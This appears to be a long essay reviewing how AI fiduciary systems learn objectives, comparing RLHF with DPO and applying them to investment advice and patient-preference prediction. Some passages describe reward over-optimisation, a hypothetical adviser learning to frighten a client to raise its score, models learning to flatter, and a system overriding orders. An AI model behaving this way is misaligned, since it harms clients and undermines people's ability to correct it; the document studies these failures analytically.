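The theorem suggests a legal remedy as well as a technical one. Because the harm depends on how far the omitted attribute can fall, a floor such as "keep six months' expenses in cash" limits it. The designer has to think of cash, but does not have to know exactly what it is worth to the client. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several proposals for limiting how hard a system optimises, which would also protect attributes that nobody thought of. A simple version would cap how much of a portfolio the system can change in a month.

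Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose making the machine avoid large side effects and letting the person revise the objective at regular intervals. Benthall and Shekman connect the problem to the duty of disclosure. A system that recognises that its objective doesn't cover a decision should tell the principal and ask for more information.

Rewarding the wrong thing can be as harmful as leaving something out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that if a reward function gives even a small reward to a means, the resulting policy can fail to ever pursue the end. Suppose a client is saving for a house. She is pleased whenever the deposit grows, and the system learns to reward a large deposit as well as the house. Buying the house would use up the deposit, so the system may keep saving forever.

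### Over-optimisation

A reward model learned from comparisons has errors, and optimisation tends to select options whose value it overestimates. Suppose a system chooses between an ordinary and an exotic portfolio. The ordinary one is worth 0 to the client, and the model's estimate of it has a typical error of 1. The exotic one is worth −1, and its typical error is 3 because few clients have held anything like it. If the errors follow a bell curve, the system picks the exotic portfolio 38 per cent of the time. If it can search through 100 portfolios of each kind, the highest estimate averages about 2.5 for the ordinary ones and 6.5 for the exotic ones, so it almost always picks an exotic one, and the client is worse off on average than with the smaller search.

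Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, and optimised language models against the smaller ones. The score from the large model first rose and then fell, while the score from the small model kept rising. When the system generated several answers and kept the best, the true score closely followed

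d(a − bd)

where d measures how far the answers have moved from those of the original model, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The true score peaks at d = a/2b and is back where it began at d = a/b. Larger reward models and more data delayed the decline.

Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. In 2024 Rafael Rafailov and others found the same rise and fall in direct preference optimisation and two related methods, often before the model had finished its first pass through the training data. This limits how much over-optimisation can count against premise 4, since a designer who switches to the direct route may still face it.

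The usual safeguard is a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* that this penalty still lets through some bad answers that the reward model overrates, and excludes good answers that are unusual. They adjust the reward model instead. In each round, the system picks the answers that the reward model scores highest, and training lowers their scores relative to ordinary answers as far as the human comparisons allow, so an answer keeps a high score only if the comparisons support it. When the adjusted model was used to pick the best of several summaries of Reddit posts, the chosen summaries beat human-written ones 39.2 per cent of the time, up from 32.0 per cent with the original reward model.

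Pessimism is close to what the law means by prudence, since the system assumes the worst about options it has little data on. But the adjusted model still has to fit the clients' comparisons, so if clients consistently preferred flattering advice, pessimism would not correct that bias.

A reward model can do well on new test examples and still lead to bad decisions. Suppose 1 test case in 1,000 concerns a highly leveraged fund, and the model overrates that fund by 10 points but is otherwise perfect. Its average error is 0.01 points. A system that maximises the score may put every client into the fund, and the model's score is then wrong by 10 points every time. Lukas Fluri and others proved a general version of this in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024). A low enough error guarantees a good policy, but for any fixed level of error, there are realistic data on which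 a model reaches that level and still leads to a very bad policy. The usual penalty for moving away from the system's original behaviour does not remove the problem. An auditor should therefore test the reward model on what the optimised system actually chooses, as well as on typical cases.

### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

The standard way to learn from comparisons assumes that people prefer whichever sequence of events contains more reward. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (Cho, Ju and colleagues, 2025) describes an objection from earlier work by W. Bradley Knox and others. If the only reward comes at the end of a task, unfinished attempts contain no reward, yet people still prefer an attempt that was going well to one that was going badly. A client saving for a house would prefer five years of steady saving to five years of gambling, although she would not yet have a house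 in either case.

Knox and colleagues suggest that people judge decisions against the best available. If so, a model fitted to people's comparisons learns each action's advantage relative to the best one, not its reward. For the client with the pot, keeping it is the best action and has an advantage of 0, while spending it has an advantage of −10. These are the altered rewards that gave the right policy in the calm market and the wrong one in the risky market.

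A later paper by Knox and others, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, found that this mistake does little harm if the environment stays the same, with one exception. The best action always has an advantage of 0, so in a task that can end, small errors in the estimates can decide whether the system finishes or goes round in circles collecting tiny rewards. Once the designer deals with this, the system learns a good policy. But the paper points out that taking the action with the highest advantage would be easier and at least as good.

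For a fiduciary, the harm comes when the market or the law changes. A model that has learned advantages instead of what the client values contains only information about which decisions were good under the old conditions, much like a directly trained policy. The system therefore can't use it to replan as the designer expects. A designer can check for this by asking clients to compare outcomes ("Would you rather retire at 62 with this income or at 67 with that one?") instead of decisions.

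Cho and colleagues identify another way an algorithm can misread comparisons. Suppose clients have seen a share fund run by a poor manager and a bond fund run by a good one, and they prefer the bond fund's results. An algorithm that assumes both funds were well managed will attribute the difference to the funds or to luck. Cho and colleagues record which policy produced each example and account for that policy's quality, which improved performance in simulated robot tasks. A designer using old client records could note who was managing the money.

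### Learning while in use

Benthall and Shekman advise against letting a system keep updating its reward function after release, because the system could then manipulate the process it is learning from.

Suppose an AI adviser scores 1 for each year it meets the client's goal, and learns that goal from her latest reactions. She wants growth, and the adviser reaches her target in six years out of ten, so its average score is 0.6. If it sends her enough alarming news, she will ask to hold cash instead, a goal it can meet every year. Its average score then rises to 1, and her satisfaction may rise too, although she will have much less to retire on. Training rewards whatever raises the score, so the system could learn to frighten her without anyone programming it to.

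An assistance game reduces this incentive because it treats her reactions only as evidence of her goal. If the system accounts for having frightened her, her request for cash should barely change its estimate of that goal. This works only if the system accurately models how news affects her, and it does not help when her goals really change.

Freezing the reward function also has a drawback, since Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that regular revision can protect people from an incomplete objective. The two recommendations are compatible if the system has no control over the revisions. For example, a human adviser could interview the client once a year, without questions or materials that the system chose, and the designer could update the reward function from the interview. Clients whose goals change between interviews would need a way to ask for an earlier one.

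### Duties that a reward on states cannot express

Some duties don't fit into a reward function that scores each state and action separately. Suppose a trustee manages money for two beneficiaries in the same position. Fund A and Fund B are equally suitable, but the trustee must put both beneficiaries in the same fund. The designer has to choose four rewards, one for each beneficiary in each fund, and no choice gives both ways of keeping the beneficiaries together a higher total than both ways of splitting them.

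No four rewards can make AA and BB each score higher than both AB and BA. AA and BB together use each of the four rewards once, and so do AB and BA, so the two pairs have the same total.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), David Abel and others considered tasks defined by a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. They proved that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward function can express, and gave efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward function if one exists.

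The trustee's case is easy to fix. If the state records which fund the first beneficiary received, the designer can penalise a different choice for the second. A rule outside the reward function would also work. The same solution works for many procedural duties, including the duty to disclose a conflict of interest before acting, but the designer can record the right facts only if they know about the duty.

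Duties about motives are harder to capture in a reward function. Benthall and Shekman explain that impartiality allows a fiduciary to treat beneficiaries unequally, as long as neither self-interest nor favouritism influences the decision. The same division of money can therefore be loyal or disloyal depending on the reason for it, but a reward for outcomes scores it the same either way. To tell which it was, an auditor would have to look at how the system was built and what information it used.

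### When the model should give way to an order

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), by Smitha Milli, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Stuart Russell, compares a robot that follows a person's orders with one that uses the orders to infer what the person wants. If the person sometimes gives the wrong order, the second robot can do better because it can recognise an order that doesn't fit the others.

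Suppose a client says each month whether to keep or sell a fund, and is right 80 per cent of the time. She has said "keep" five times and now says "sell". If nothing else has changed and her errors are independent, the odds that keeping is right are 4⁴ to 1, or 256 to 1. An obedient system would sell the fund, but a system that infers her preferences would keep it and would nearly always be right.

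Now suppose she is selling because she has found a house, and the model contains nothing about houses. It still calculates odds of 256 to 1, because it can explain the new order only as a slip. Milli and her co-authors found that a robot performs worse when its model leaves out something the person cares about or misjudges how rational the person is. Armstrong and Mindermann cite the paper as a warning that a wrong model of someone's rewards can lead to disastrous decisions made with high confidence.

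Milli and her co-authors suggest that robots should sometimes depart from orders but err on the side of obedience, and study how a robot could detect that its model is wrong. How far a system should err towards obedience depends on the stakes. If ignoring a mistaken order gains the client 10 and ignoring a sound one loses her 40, the system should ignore an order only when it is more than 80 per cent sure that it is mistaken. The odds of 256 to 1 would easily meet this threshold if they were reliable. But if as few as one in four of her surprising orders has a reason that the model cannot represent, the system should do as she says or ask her why.

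## Whether the two routes differ when the data are the same

According to Premise 2, a policy trained directly on people's feedback comes to match what they approve of. This counts against the direct route only if a reward function fitted to the same feedback would lead to a different policy. The papers in Benthall and Shekman's footnote can't settle whether it would, because methods such as Policy Shaping also used a reward written by a programmer. Comparisons between answers allow a cleaner test, because a designer can use the same comparisons for RLHF or for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model.

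### How DPO skips the reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived DPO from the objective that RLHF already uses. In the second stage of RLHF, the designer wants a policy π that earns a high reward without moving far from a *reference policy* π₀, usually the language model as it was before this stage. For a question x and the policy's answers y, training maximises

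E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) ]

The second term is a penalty for making answers more likely than they were under the reference policy. Here β is the strength of the penalty, not a discount factor. For any reward function, the best policy is

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

This policy multiplies each answer's original probability by a number that grows exponentially with the answer's reward, then divides the results by their total, Z(x), so that they add up to 1. The objective equals β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how much π differs from this policy. The divergence is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise, so no other policy does better.

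RLHF uses this relationship to get from a reward to a policy. Rafailov and colleagues turned it round, to find the reward for which a given policy would be best:

r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is very hard to compute, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But Z(x) is the same for both answers to a question, so it cancels out of the difference in reward that the Bradley-Terry model uses. If people preferred answer w to answer l, the loss for that comparison is

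−log σ( β log( π(w | x) / π₀(w | x) ) − β log( π(l | x) / π₀(l | x) ) )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts a difference in reward into a probability. DPO adjusts the policy to make the total loss as small as possible. Each step makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, and the step is larger when the policy has the pair in the wrong order.

The term β log(π/π₀) is the policy's *implicit reward*, which measures how much more likely training has made an answer. A model trained with DPO therefore contains a reward function, although nobody fitted one separately.

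Neither route can recover the overall level of reward from comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a question does not change people's preferences or the best policy. A client who picks the better of two terrible funds produces the same data as one who picks the better of two good ones. To learn whether the client should buy either fund, the designer has to include "buy neither" among the options.

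### Learning to flatter by either route

A client asks an AI adviser whether her plan to retire at 55 is sound. Before training, the model is equally likely to praise the plan or to warn her that her savings will run out. People who compare the two answers prefer the praise 80 per cent of the time.

In RLHF, the reward model fits these comparisons best if the praise scores ln 4 (about 1.39) more than the warning, because σ(ln 4) = 0.8. The best policy then multiplies the original odds of 1 to 1 by exp(ln 4 / β). With β = 1, the odds become 4 to 1, so the model praises the plan 80 per cent of the time. With β = 0.5, a weaker penalty, the odds become 16 to 1, so it praises the plan about 94 per cent of the time.

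In DPO, the loss is smallest when the implicit rewards of the two answers differ by ln 4. Since both answers started out equally likely, β times the logarithm of the new odds must equal ln 4. The odds are again 4 to 1 with β = 1 and 16 to 1 with β = 0.5, so both routes produce the same amount of flattery.

The trained model matches the share of people who prefer praise only if β = 1. A weaker penalty exaggerates the majority's preference. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes the extreme case, preference collapse: with no penalty, the best policy always gives the highest-scoring answer. The client would then never see the warning, although people chose it one time in five.

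In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved that the two routes agree much more generally. If the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions, and training finds the best fit, both routes produce the same policy, no matter how many comparisons there are or which answers they cover. With a reference policy, the proof also requires that the model can represent the best of all possible policies. Swamy and colleagues add that a reward model can only lose information about people's preferences, because everything it learns about them comes from the comparisons.

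Premise 2 is therefore true of both DPO and RLHF in this case, so it gives no reason to choose one over the other.

### When a model cannot represent the truth

Even a language model with billions of parameters has far fewer parameters than there are possible questions and answers, so the conditions for exact agreement rarely hold. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) worked out what happens when these conditions fail, assuming unlimited comparisons and perfect training. They scored each policy by the average true reward of its answers minus the penalty, where the true reward is the reward function that generated people's comparisons.

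| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy model can represent the best policy** | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| **Policy model cannot** | RLHF at least as good | Neither is always better |

DPO has the advantage when the policy can represent people's preferences but the reward model is too simple to. For example, people might prefer cautious advice for clients with children and bolder advice for everyone else. If the reward model cannot represent that difference, RLHF trains the policy on an average of the two preferences. DPO can fit a capable policy directly to the comparisons.

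When only the policy model is too simple, DPO can leave the policy worse than before training. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) constructed an example with three answers, which here can be recommendations of Funds A, B and C. The rewards behind people's comparisons are 1, 2 and 0. The policy has one adjustable number, θ, and recommends the funds with probabilities in the ratio e^θ : e^(−θ) : 1. Training starts at θ = 0, where all three funds are equally likely and the average reward is 1.

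Almost all the comparisons are between A and C, and people prefer A in 73 per cent of them. DPO can match this figure only by raising θ, which also makes B, the best fund, less likely. Gopalan and colleagues proved the result for strong penalties, but it also holds at β = 1, where θ rises to about 1, the model recommends B only 9 per cent of the time, and the average reward falls to 0.85. In RLHF, the reward model can learn B's score from the few comparisons that include it, because the data are unlimited. The second stage then lowers θ to about −1, the model recommends B about 66 per cent of the time, and the average reward rises to 1.42.

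If most comparisons had been between A and B, DPO would have moved θ in the right direction. So when the policy is limited, the result of DPO depends on which pairs the designer showed people.

Gopalan and colleagues also proposed a repair, AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number for each answer in the data to absorb the part of the reward that the policy can't represent. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on comparisons of general chat and then tested it on difficult questions in subjects such as law and chemistry. It answered 39 per cent correctly after AuxDPO, compared with 27 per cent after DPO and 25 per cent before either. At least some of DPO's weakness therefore comes from its loss function rather than from training a policy directly.

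Shi and colleagues tested their predictions with GPT-2 Large, a small language model, using another model's harmlessness scores as the true reward. They limited the policy by freezing half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last part. RLHF did better when only the policy was limited, and DPO did better when only the reward model was. When both were limited, RLHF did worse, which they attribute to a particularly weak reward model.

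These experiments used online DPO, which collects new comparisons of the policy's latest answers during training. Shi and colleagues proved that online DPO can't always close the gap when only the policy falls short. But it can beat RLHF if the policy and the reward model fall short in the same way.

### Learning from few comparisons

No designer has unlimited comparisons, and a single client will answer only so many questions. Shi and colleagues constructed a task in which a reward model can learn from much less data than DPO needs. Each answer consists of two tokens. The first token has d features, of which only k affect the reward. With n comparisons, the reward model's error can be as low as roughly

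k log d / n

while no way of fitting the DPO policy can get the error in its implicit reward below roughly

d / n

If 10 features out of 1,000 matter, k log d is about 69, so DPO's error is about 14 times as large, ignoring constants. This is because the policy generates the first token before the second, so the probability it gives to a first token must reflect both that token's reward and how good the possible second tokens are. The value of those second tokens can depend on all 1,000 features, so the policy has a complicated target even though the reward is simple.

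In this proof, the reward model achieves the lower error only if the designer makes it look for a small set of features, which is slow when there are many to search through. Shi and colleagues also analyse a faster method, whose guaranteed error is about √(k log d / n). Their lower limit for DPO holds only when n is at least about d², which is a million comparisons in this example. At that point the faster method's guarantee is about 0.008, whereas DPO's is about 0.001. The faster method may do better than its guarantee, but the proof doesn't show that it has a lower error than DPO.

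Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) also object, in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, that the result relies on an unusual type of reward model and a method tailored to one reward.

Shi and colleagues' experiment on sample size is easier to apply. They used between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons in which people had judged which answer was better or which was safer. As the number fell, an ordinary reward model outperformed the implicit reward from DPO on both kinds of judgement. This matters for a fiduciary system that must learn about one client, especially if the client's choices depend on a few things, such as fees, risk and access to cash.

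A designer can also learn more from each comparison by choosing the pairs carefully. Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, point out that fitting a reward model and running DPO both fail to directly maximise the reward behind people's comparisons. Their method sometimes pairs an answer that the current policy leans towards with one it leans away from, which brings the training steps closer to those that would maximise that reward. In tests with a reward model standing in for human judges, this reduced the labelling and computing needed by more than 40 per cent when DPO was repeated on fresh comparisons.

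### Simple goals and complicated policies

Swamy and colleagues' proof makes the success of RLHF in practice rather puzzling. They use a maze to show how learning a reward model first could still have an advantage. A reward model can learn from a few examples that a good path reaches the exit without going through a wall, whereas learning the policy directly requires examples showing which way to go at every point in the maze.

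They suggest that in many tasks the reward is simpler than the best policy. Neural networks often learn simple functions from less data, even when they could represent complicated ones. In that case, RLHF would first find a simple reward and then consider only the policies that are best for rewards of that kind, while DPO has to search among all policies.

To test this explanation, the researchers trained models to summarise Reddit posts. Both routes started from the same model and the same human comparisons, and both used DPO's loss to train the policy. In the two-stage route, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model picked the best and the worst, and the policy trained on those pairs. GPT-4o judged the results. The two-stage route's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the gap stayed about the same at different amounts of data. Nearly tripling the number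 of posts in the second stage made almost no difference, so extra training doesn't seem to explain the gap. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked good summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging summaries is simpler than writing them.

If the explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when the policy is as simple as the reward. The researchers tested this first with two-word summaries, where adding the second stage improved the win rate by at most about 1 percentage point. They then scored ordinary summaries by how many words each shared, in order, with a human-written summary. A reward model could predict this score only if it had learned the human summary, and a policy that had learned the summary could output it. Adding the second stage brought no improvement in this test.

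These were good tests because they could have disproved the explanation, but they all involved summaries. Swamy and colleagues expect a larger advantage in tasks that require long-range planning, which they did not test. By their reasoning, a separate reward model might help a lot with planning withdrawals over a 30-year retirement but little with approving or rejecting single payments.

The coverage of the comparison data may also explain part of the gap. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof that methods like DPO need comparisons covering every answer the policy might give, while online reinforcement learning needs them to cover only the best policy's answers. RLHF applies its penalty to answers the policy generates during training, so it can correct a policy that drifts towards unusual answers. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes to the gap, but cite experiments in which adding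 such a penalty to DPO did not close the gap completely.

### Implicit reward models

A designer can also use the implicit reward from DPO to score answers, like an ordinary reward model. Razin and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward model, training both from the same language models on the same data with the same loss, so that they differed only in how they calculate the score. An ordinary, or explicit, reward model uses its internal representation of the whole answer, which tends to reflect meaning. An implicit one uses the probabilities of the individual tokens, which depend more on wording.

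In one experiment, the researchers trained both kinds to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed. Both kinds ranked the original answers perfectly. After the researchers reworded the answers, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models were right only 2 per cent of the time, far less often than if they had guessed. Tests on more realistic data, with six language models trained on general chat, showed smaller differences:

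| Test data | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Similar conversations | 75% correct | 65% correct |
| Reworded or translated answers | 67% | 60% |
| Mathematics and code | 62% | 72% |

A fiduciary system should give "move everything into shares" and "put the whole pot in equities" the same score, and explicit models are more likely to do so. But the implicit models did better on unfamiliar subjects, and neither kind was accurate enough to rely on without other checks.

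One proposed reason for the lower accuracy of implicit models is that they have to learn to produce good answers as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues disproved this with a mathematical argument and a puzzle about finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. An implicit model recognised correct routes 99 per cent of the time but could not produce a single one. They accept that the difference between judging and producing answers may still explain why policies trained with RLHF do better, but suggest that DPO's sensitivity to wording may be another cause.

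### Older comparisons on larger models

Shi and colleagues review several larger experiments, including two from 2024 that mostly favoured RLHF. Xu and others found that DPO could produce policies that exploit answers unlike any in the training data. A carefully tuned version of PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, consistently beat DPO on their benchmarks. Ivison and others found that RLHF could outperform DPO with a good reward model.

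Rafailov and colleagues found in 2023 that DPO did as well as PPO or better on models of up to 6 billion parameters. Shi and colleagues attribute one of those results to a weak reward model. The models in all these experiments are now old, so the results are weak evidence of which method would do better today. But they fit Shi and colleagues' theory, in which the outcome depends largely on the quality of the reward model.

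### What direct training can lose

The derivation of DPO suits language models because the next state is always the old text plus the new token. Cho and colleagues point out that in many other tasks, chance also affects the next state.

An investment client might compare two years of trading and prefer the year in which a reckless bet paid off. Training a policy directly on her preference would make the bet more likely. A designer could instead use her preference to learn how much she values the final sums, and combine those values with a separate estimate of the risks. That policy could reject the bet, even though she was right to prefer its result. This works only if the risk estimate is sound and the reward function scores outcomes, because one that scored the trades themselves would favour the bet too.

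Swamy and colleagues explain that the implicit reward for each token is closer to an estimate of long-term value than to a reward. Like a learned advantage, it therefore helps little with replanning when conditions change. A chatbot's separate reward model often has the same limitation, because it scores recommendations instead of what happens to the client afterwards.

### Scoring well and serving the client

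All the comparisons of RLHF and DPO measure success by the reward behind people's choices or by a stand-in for it, such as GPT-4o's verdicts. None measures whether that reward represents the person's interests. The retirement example shows how far the two can diverge. People's choices imply a reward of 1.39 for the praise and 0 for the warning, but the warning could be worth 1 to the client and the praise nothing.

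| Policy | Chance of praise | Average reward behind the comparisons | Average value to the client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Either route, β = 1 | 80% | 1.11 | 0.20 |
| Either route, β = 0.5 | 94% | 1.30 | 0.06 |

The policy with the highest average reward is the worst for the client. A more efficient method would add to the problem, because it would need fewer comparisons to learn that people like praise. If praise is one of the few features that drive people's choices, a reward model trained to rely on a small number of features may pick it up sooner than DPO would.

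Efficiency helps the client when the people making the comparisons judge her interests well. If experienced trustees preferred the warning 80 per cent of the time, both routes with β = 1 would learn to give it 80 per cent of the time. Trustees' time is expensive, so a designer might have only a few hundred of their comparisons. Learning a reward function first would then be worth trying, especially for a task with a simple goal and a complicated plan. The designer should also train a policy with DPO on the same comparisons and ask trustees who took no part in the training to judge both policies.

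## The choice in three fiduciary jobs

The experiments that compared RLHF with DPO mostly measured how well language models chatted or summarised posts. The designer of a system for a particular fiduciary job also needs to know what records exist, what the law counts as the principal's interests, and how anyone would notice a breach. These differ greatly between managing savings, treating an unconscious patient and negotiating a refund.

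### Investment advice

A robo-adviser, an automated service that manages clients' portfolios, usually uses an online questionnaire to find out how much risk a client will tolerate. *Robo-advising* (Alsabah, Capponi and colleagues, 2019) cites experiments that give reason to doubt the answers. In one, the same investors filled in six standard questionnaires, and the results correlated only weakly. In another, people accepted more risk in hypothetical choices than in real ones.

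Their alternative is to learn from the portfolios that clients pick themselves. A designer could use this record to train a policy that holds the same mix of shares and safe assets as the client. Alsabah and colleagues instead take the reward-based route and estimate one number, θ, for how much the client dislikes risk. In the version they simulate, a portfolio is worth

expected return − θ × variance of the return

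Suppose that shares have an average return μ with standard deviation σ, and that a safe asset returns r. The best fraction to hold in shares is then

w = (μ − r) / (2θσ²)

so the adviser can work backwards from the fraction a client chooses to her θ. In one of the simulated markets, shares return 0.875 per cent a month on average, with a standard deviation of 4 per cent, and the safe asset returns 0.2 per cent. A client with a θ of 5.2 should hold 41 per cent of her money in shares.

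Clients make mistakes, but the method assumes that they are right on average. In the simulation, this client may choose as if her θ were anywhere from 2.2 to 8.2, which means holding from 96 down to 26 per cent in shares. The adviser asks her to choose several times and averages the values of θ that her choices imply.

Alsabah and colleagues assume that each request takes the client an hour of research, which they value at $29.51, based on median household income in the United States. That is 0.08 per cent of an average account of $37,500. Their adviser asks five times in each of three kinds of market, which takes about $440 worth of the client's time, and then decides alone. Within two years, its simulated results were close to those of an adviser that knew every client's θ from the start. It also did better than clients who chose for themselves, even when the value of their research time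 was not deducted, because the adviser averaged out the clients' mistakes.

After five choices, the estimate of this client's θ is typically off by about 0.8. Finding θ to the nearest 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence could take about 25,000 choices per market under the researchers' most general guarantee. But an error of 0.8 would only move her holding in shares to 35 or 48 per cent and cost her less than $2 a month, so the reward function can be fairly inaccurate here without doing much harm.

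Copying her choices would do almost as well in this simulation. A policy that held the average of her five choices in each market would cost her less than $2 a month more than the learned θ. Because θ can differ between markets in this model, the adviser has to ask again in each one, just as a copied policy would need new examples. A learned θ is more useful when something changes within a market, such as a fund's fee, because the adviser can recompute the best portfolio without asking her again.

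The researchers let θ vary because investors tend to take more risk after markets have done well. They treat this as a real preference, although an adviser might consider it a mistake to buy more shares after prices have risen. They also cite a study in which a robo-adviser reduced trend chasing among its users. As with other identifiability problems, one cannot tell from the client's choices which view is right, or whether a client is always too cautious.

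A conversation might provide the missing evidence. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 60 participants, who each played investors described in short stories. An AI adviser built on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, asked about the investor's preferences and then discussed four companies. The participant ranked the companies, and the researchers compared that ranking with an expert's.

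The AI adviser captured 70 per cent of the preferences, compared with 85 per cent for a human expert and 50 per cent for guessing. It came close to the expert on two of the three investors, but for a risk-taking investor who looked for undervalued companies it captured 53 per cent and the expert 89 per cent. Some participants confused terms such as "growth stock" and "value stock", and the model sometimes invented preferences when their answers were unsure or contradictory. Participants' rankings correlated at 0.48 with the expert's when the personalised adviser had captured more than half of the preferences, and at −0.23 when it hadn't. In the second case, its advice led them towards the wrong companies.

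| Adviser | Correlation with the expert's ranking | Willingness to use it (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Not personalised | 0.11 | 5.3 |
| Personalised | 0.31 | 5.5 |
| Personalised, conscientious manner | 0.26 | 4.9 |
| Personalised, extroverted manner | 0.12 | 5.5 |

One group of participants compared the first two advisers and gave them similar ratings on almost every question. Participants in another group compared the last two and were significantly more willing to use the extroverted one, although they ranked the companies less well after talking to it. The extroverted adviser used more positive language and tended to skip serious drawbacks. A designer who trained an adviser on these ratings would probably make it more extroverted. Newer models may well be better at finding out what clients want, but clients would still lack the knowledge to judge the advice.

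For investing, a short and explicit reward function is probably the best choice. The prudent investor rule already requires a trustee to weigh risk against return, and a designer can estimate the few numbers the function needs from a handful of the client's choices. A language model can interview the client, state its interpretation of her answers and let her correct it before anyone computes a portfolio. Legal limits can be kept outside the reward function. In an abstract posted in Legal Theory Blog's *Lo & Ross on Large Language Models and Fiduciary Duty* (2026), Andrew Lo and Jillian Ross propose research on "compliance modules" for this purpose and compare language models with traditional robo-advisers on the duties of care and loyalty.

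### Decisions for a patient who cannot decide

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want artificial nutrition to continue. Under substituted judgement, the right decision is the one she would make herself.

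*Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this standard into a question about what the patient would have decided and a claim that others ought to follow that decision. Where the law accepts the claim, a system only has to work out what the patient would have decided, and behaviour-based learning is designed to predict what a person would do. The main argument against copying a principal is that people hire fiduciaries for decisions they handle badly. It has little force here, since S needs a fiduciary only because she can no longer express a choice.

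Annette Rid and David Wendler had earlier proposed surveying the public about hypothetical treatments and predicting a patient's choice from traits such as age and gender. Critics objected that the choices of similar people are the wrong kind of evidence about an individual. Earp and colleagues therefore propose fine-tuning a language model on material from the patient, such as emails, medical records, transcripts of conversations with doctors and answers to questions about treatment. The model would also predict how certain the patient would be and how much say they would want their family to have.

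A designer would have to select this material carefully. Earp and colleagues suggest it could include shopping and browsing histories, which record habits as well as considered choices. Someone who ignored medical advice for ten years might still want doctors to do everything possible in an emergency. Answers to direct questions about treatment are closer to what substituted judgement requires, and the designer can give them more weight by training the model on them for longer.

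The usual alternative is to ask relatives, but even close relatives rarely predict a patient's wishes with more than 68 per cent accuracy, according to *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025). Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues replied to critics of the full personalised predictor in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (April 2026). Nobody had finished and formally tested the predictor by then, but there were results from simpler systems.

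*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used data on 1,811 Swiss people to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. The researchers trained one model on demographic data, another on data likely to be in medical records, and a third on richer information about people's preferences. All three predicted people's wishes better than the people's own partners did, with accuracy of up to 70.6 per cent. Two of the researchers, Starke and Jox, had earlier criticised the personalised predictor as too optimistic.

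Language models can also learn from a few choices. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-4 a patient's choices between pairs of cancer treatments and had it predict further choices. It was right 53 per cent of the time after five choices, barely better than guessing, and about 70 per cent after 28. In *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, the same researchers used choices between donor kidneys. GPT-4 was right 75.5 per cent of the time after one earlier choice and 80 per cent after five. Both studies used synthetic patients. The statistical model that generated the kidney patients gave each one stable preferences plus some randomness, and real patients may be less consistent.

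An accuracy of 70 per cent is also hard to interpret without knowing how many people want resuscitation. If 65 per cent did, a program that always predicted "yes" would be right 65 per cent of the time without using any information about the patient. The two possible errors also have different consequences. Suppose that letting someone die who wanted resuscitation is three times as bad as resuscitating someone who didn't. Doctors should then withhold resuscitation only if they are more than 75 per cent sure that the patient would refuse it, so a prediction of 70 per cent is not enough. Even when copying is the right aim, somebody has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is, and those values form a small reward function.

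The main difficulty is checking the predictions, since nobody can ask the patient. Researchers can test a predictor on people who can still decide, but people's wishes may change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 per cent of patients unpredictably changed their preferences about end-of-life care. Earp and colleagues reply that this problem affects relatives and written instructions too. They also report that two commentators, Ballantyne and Style, suggested the system could draft instructions for people to approve or edit while still competent. That would be a stronger safeguard than any accuracy score, because the final document would contain the patient's own decisions.

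Other critics argue that a machine cannot respect a patient's autonomy because it doesn't understand the patient's reasons. Earp and colleagues answer that nobody demands this of relatives, who may correctly report what a patient wanted without knowing why. This is a good reply for situations the patient had in mind, but reasons matter more when circumstances change. For example, a patient who refused a ventilator because she was afraid of dying in hospital might accept one at home.

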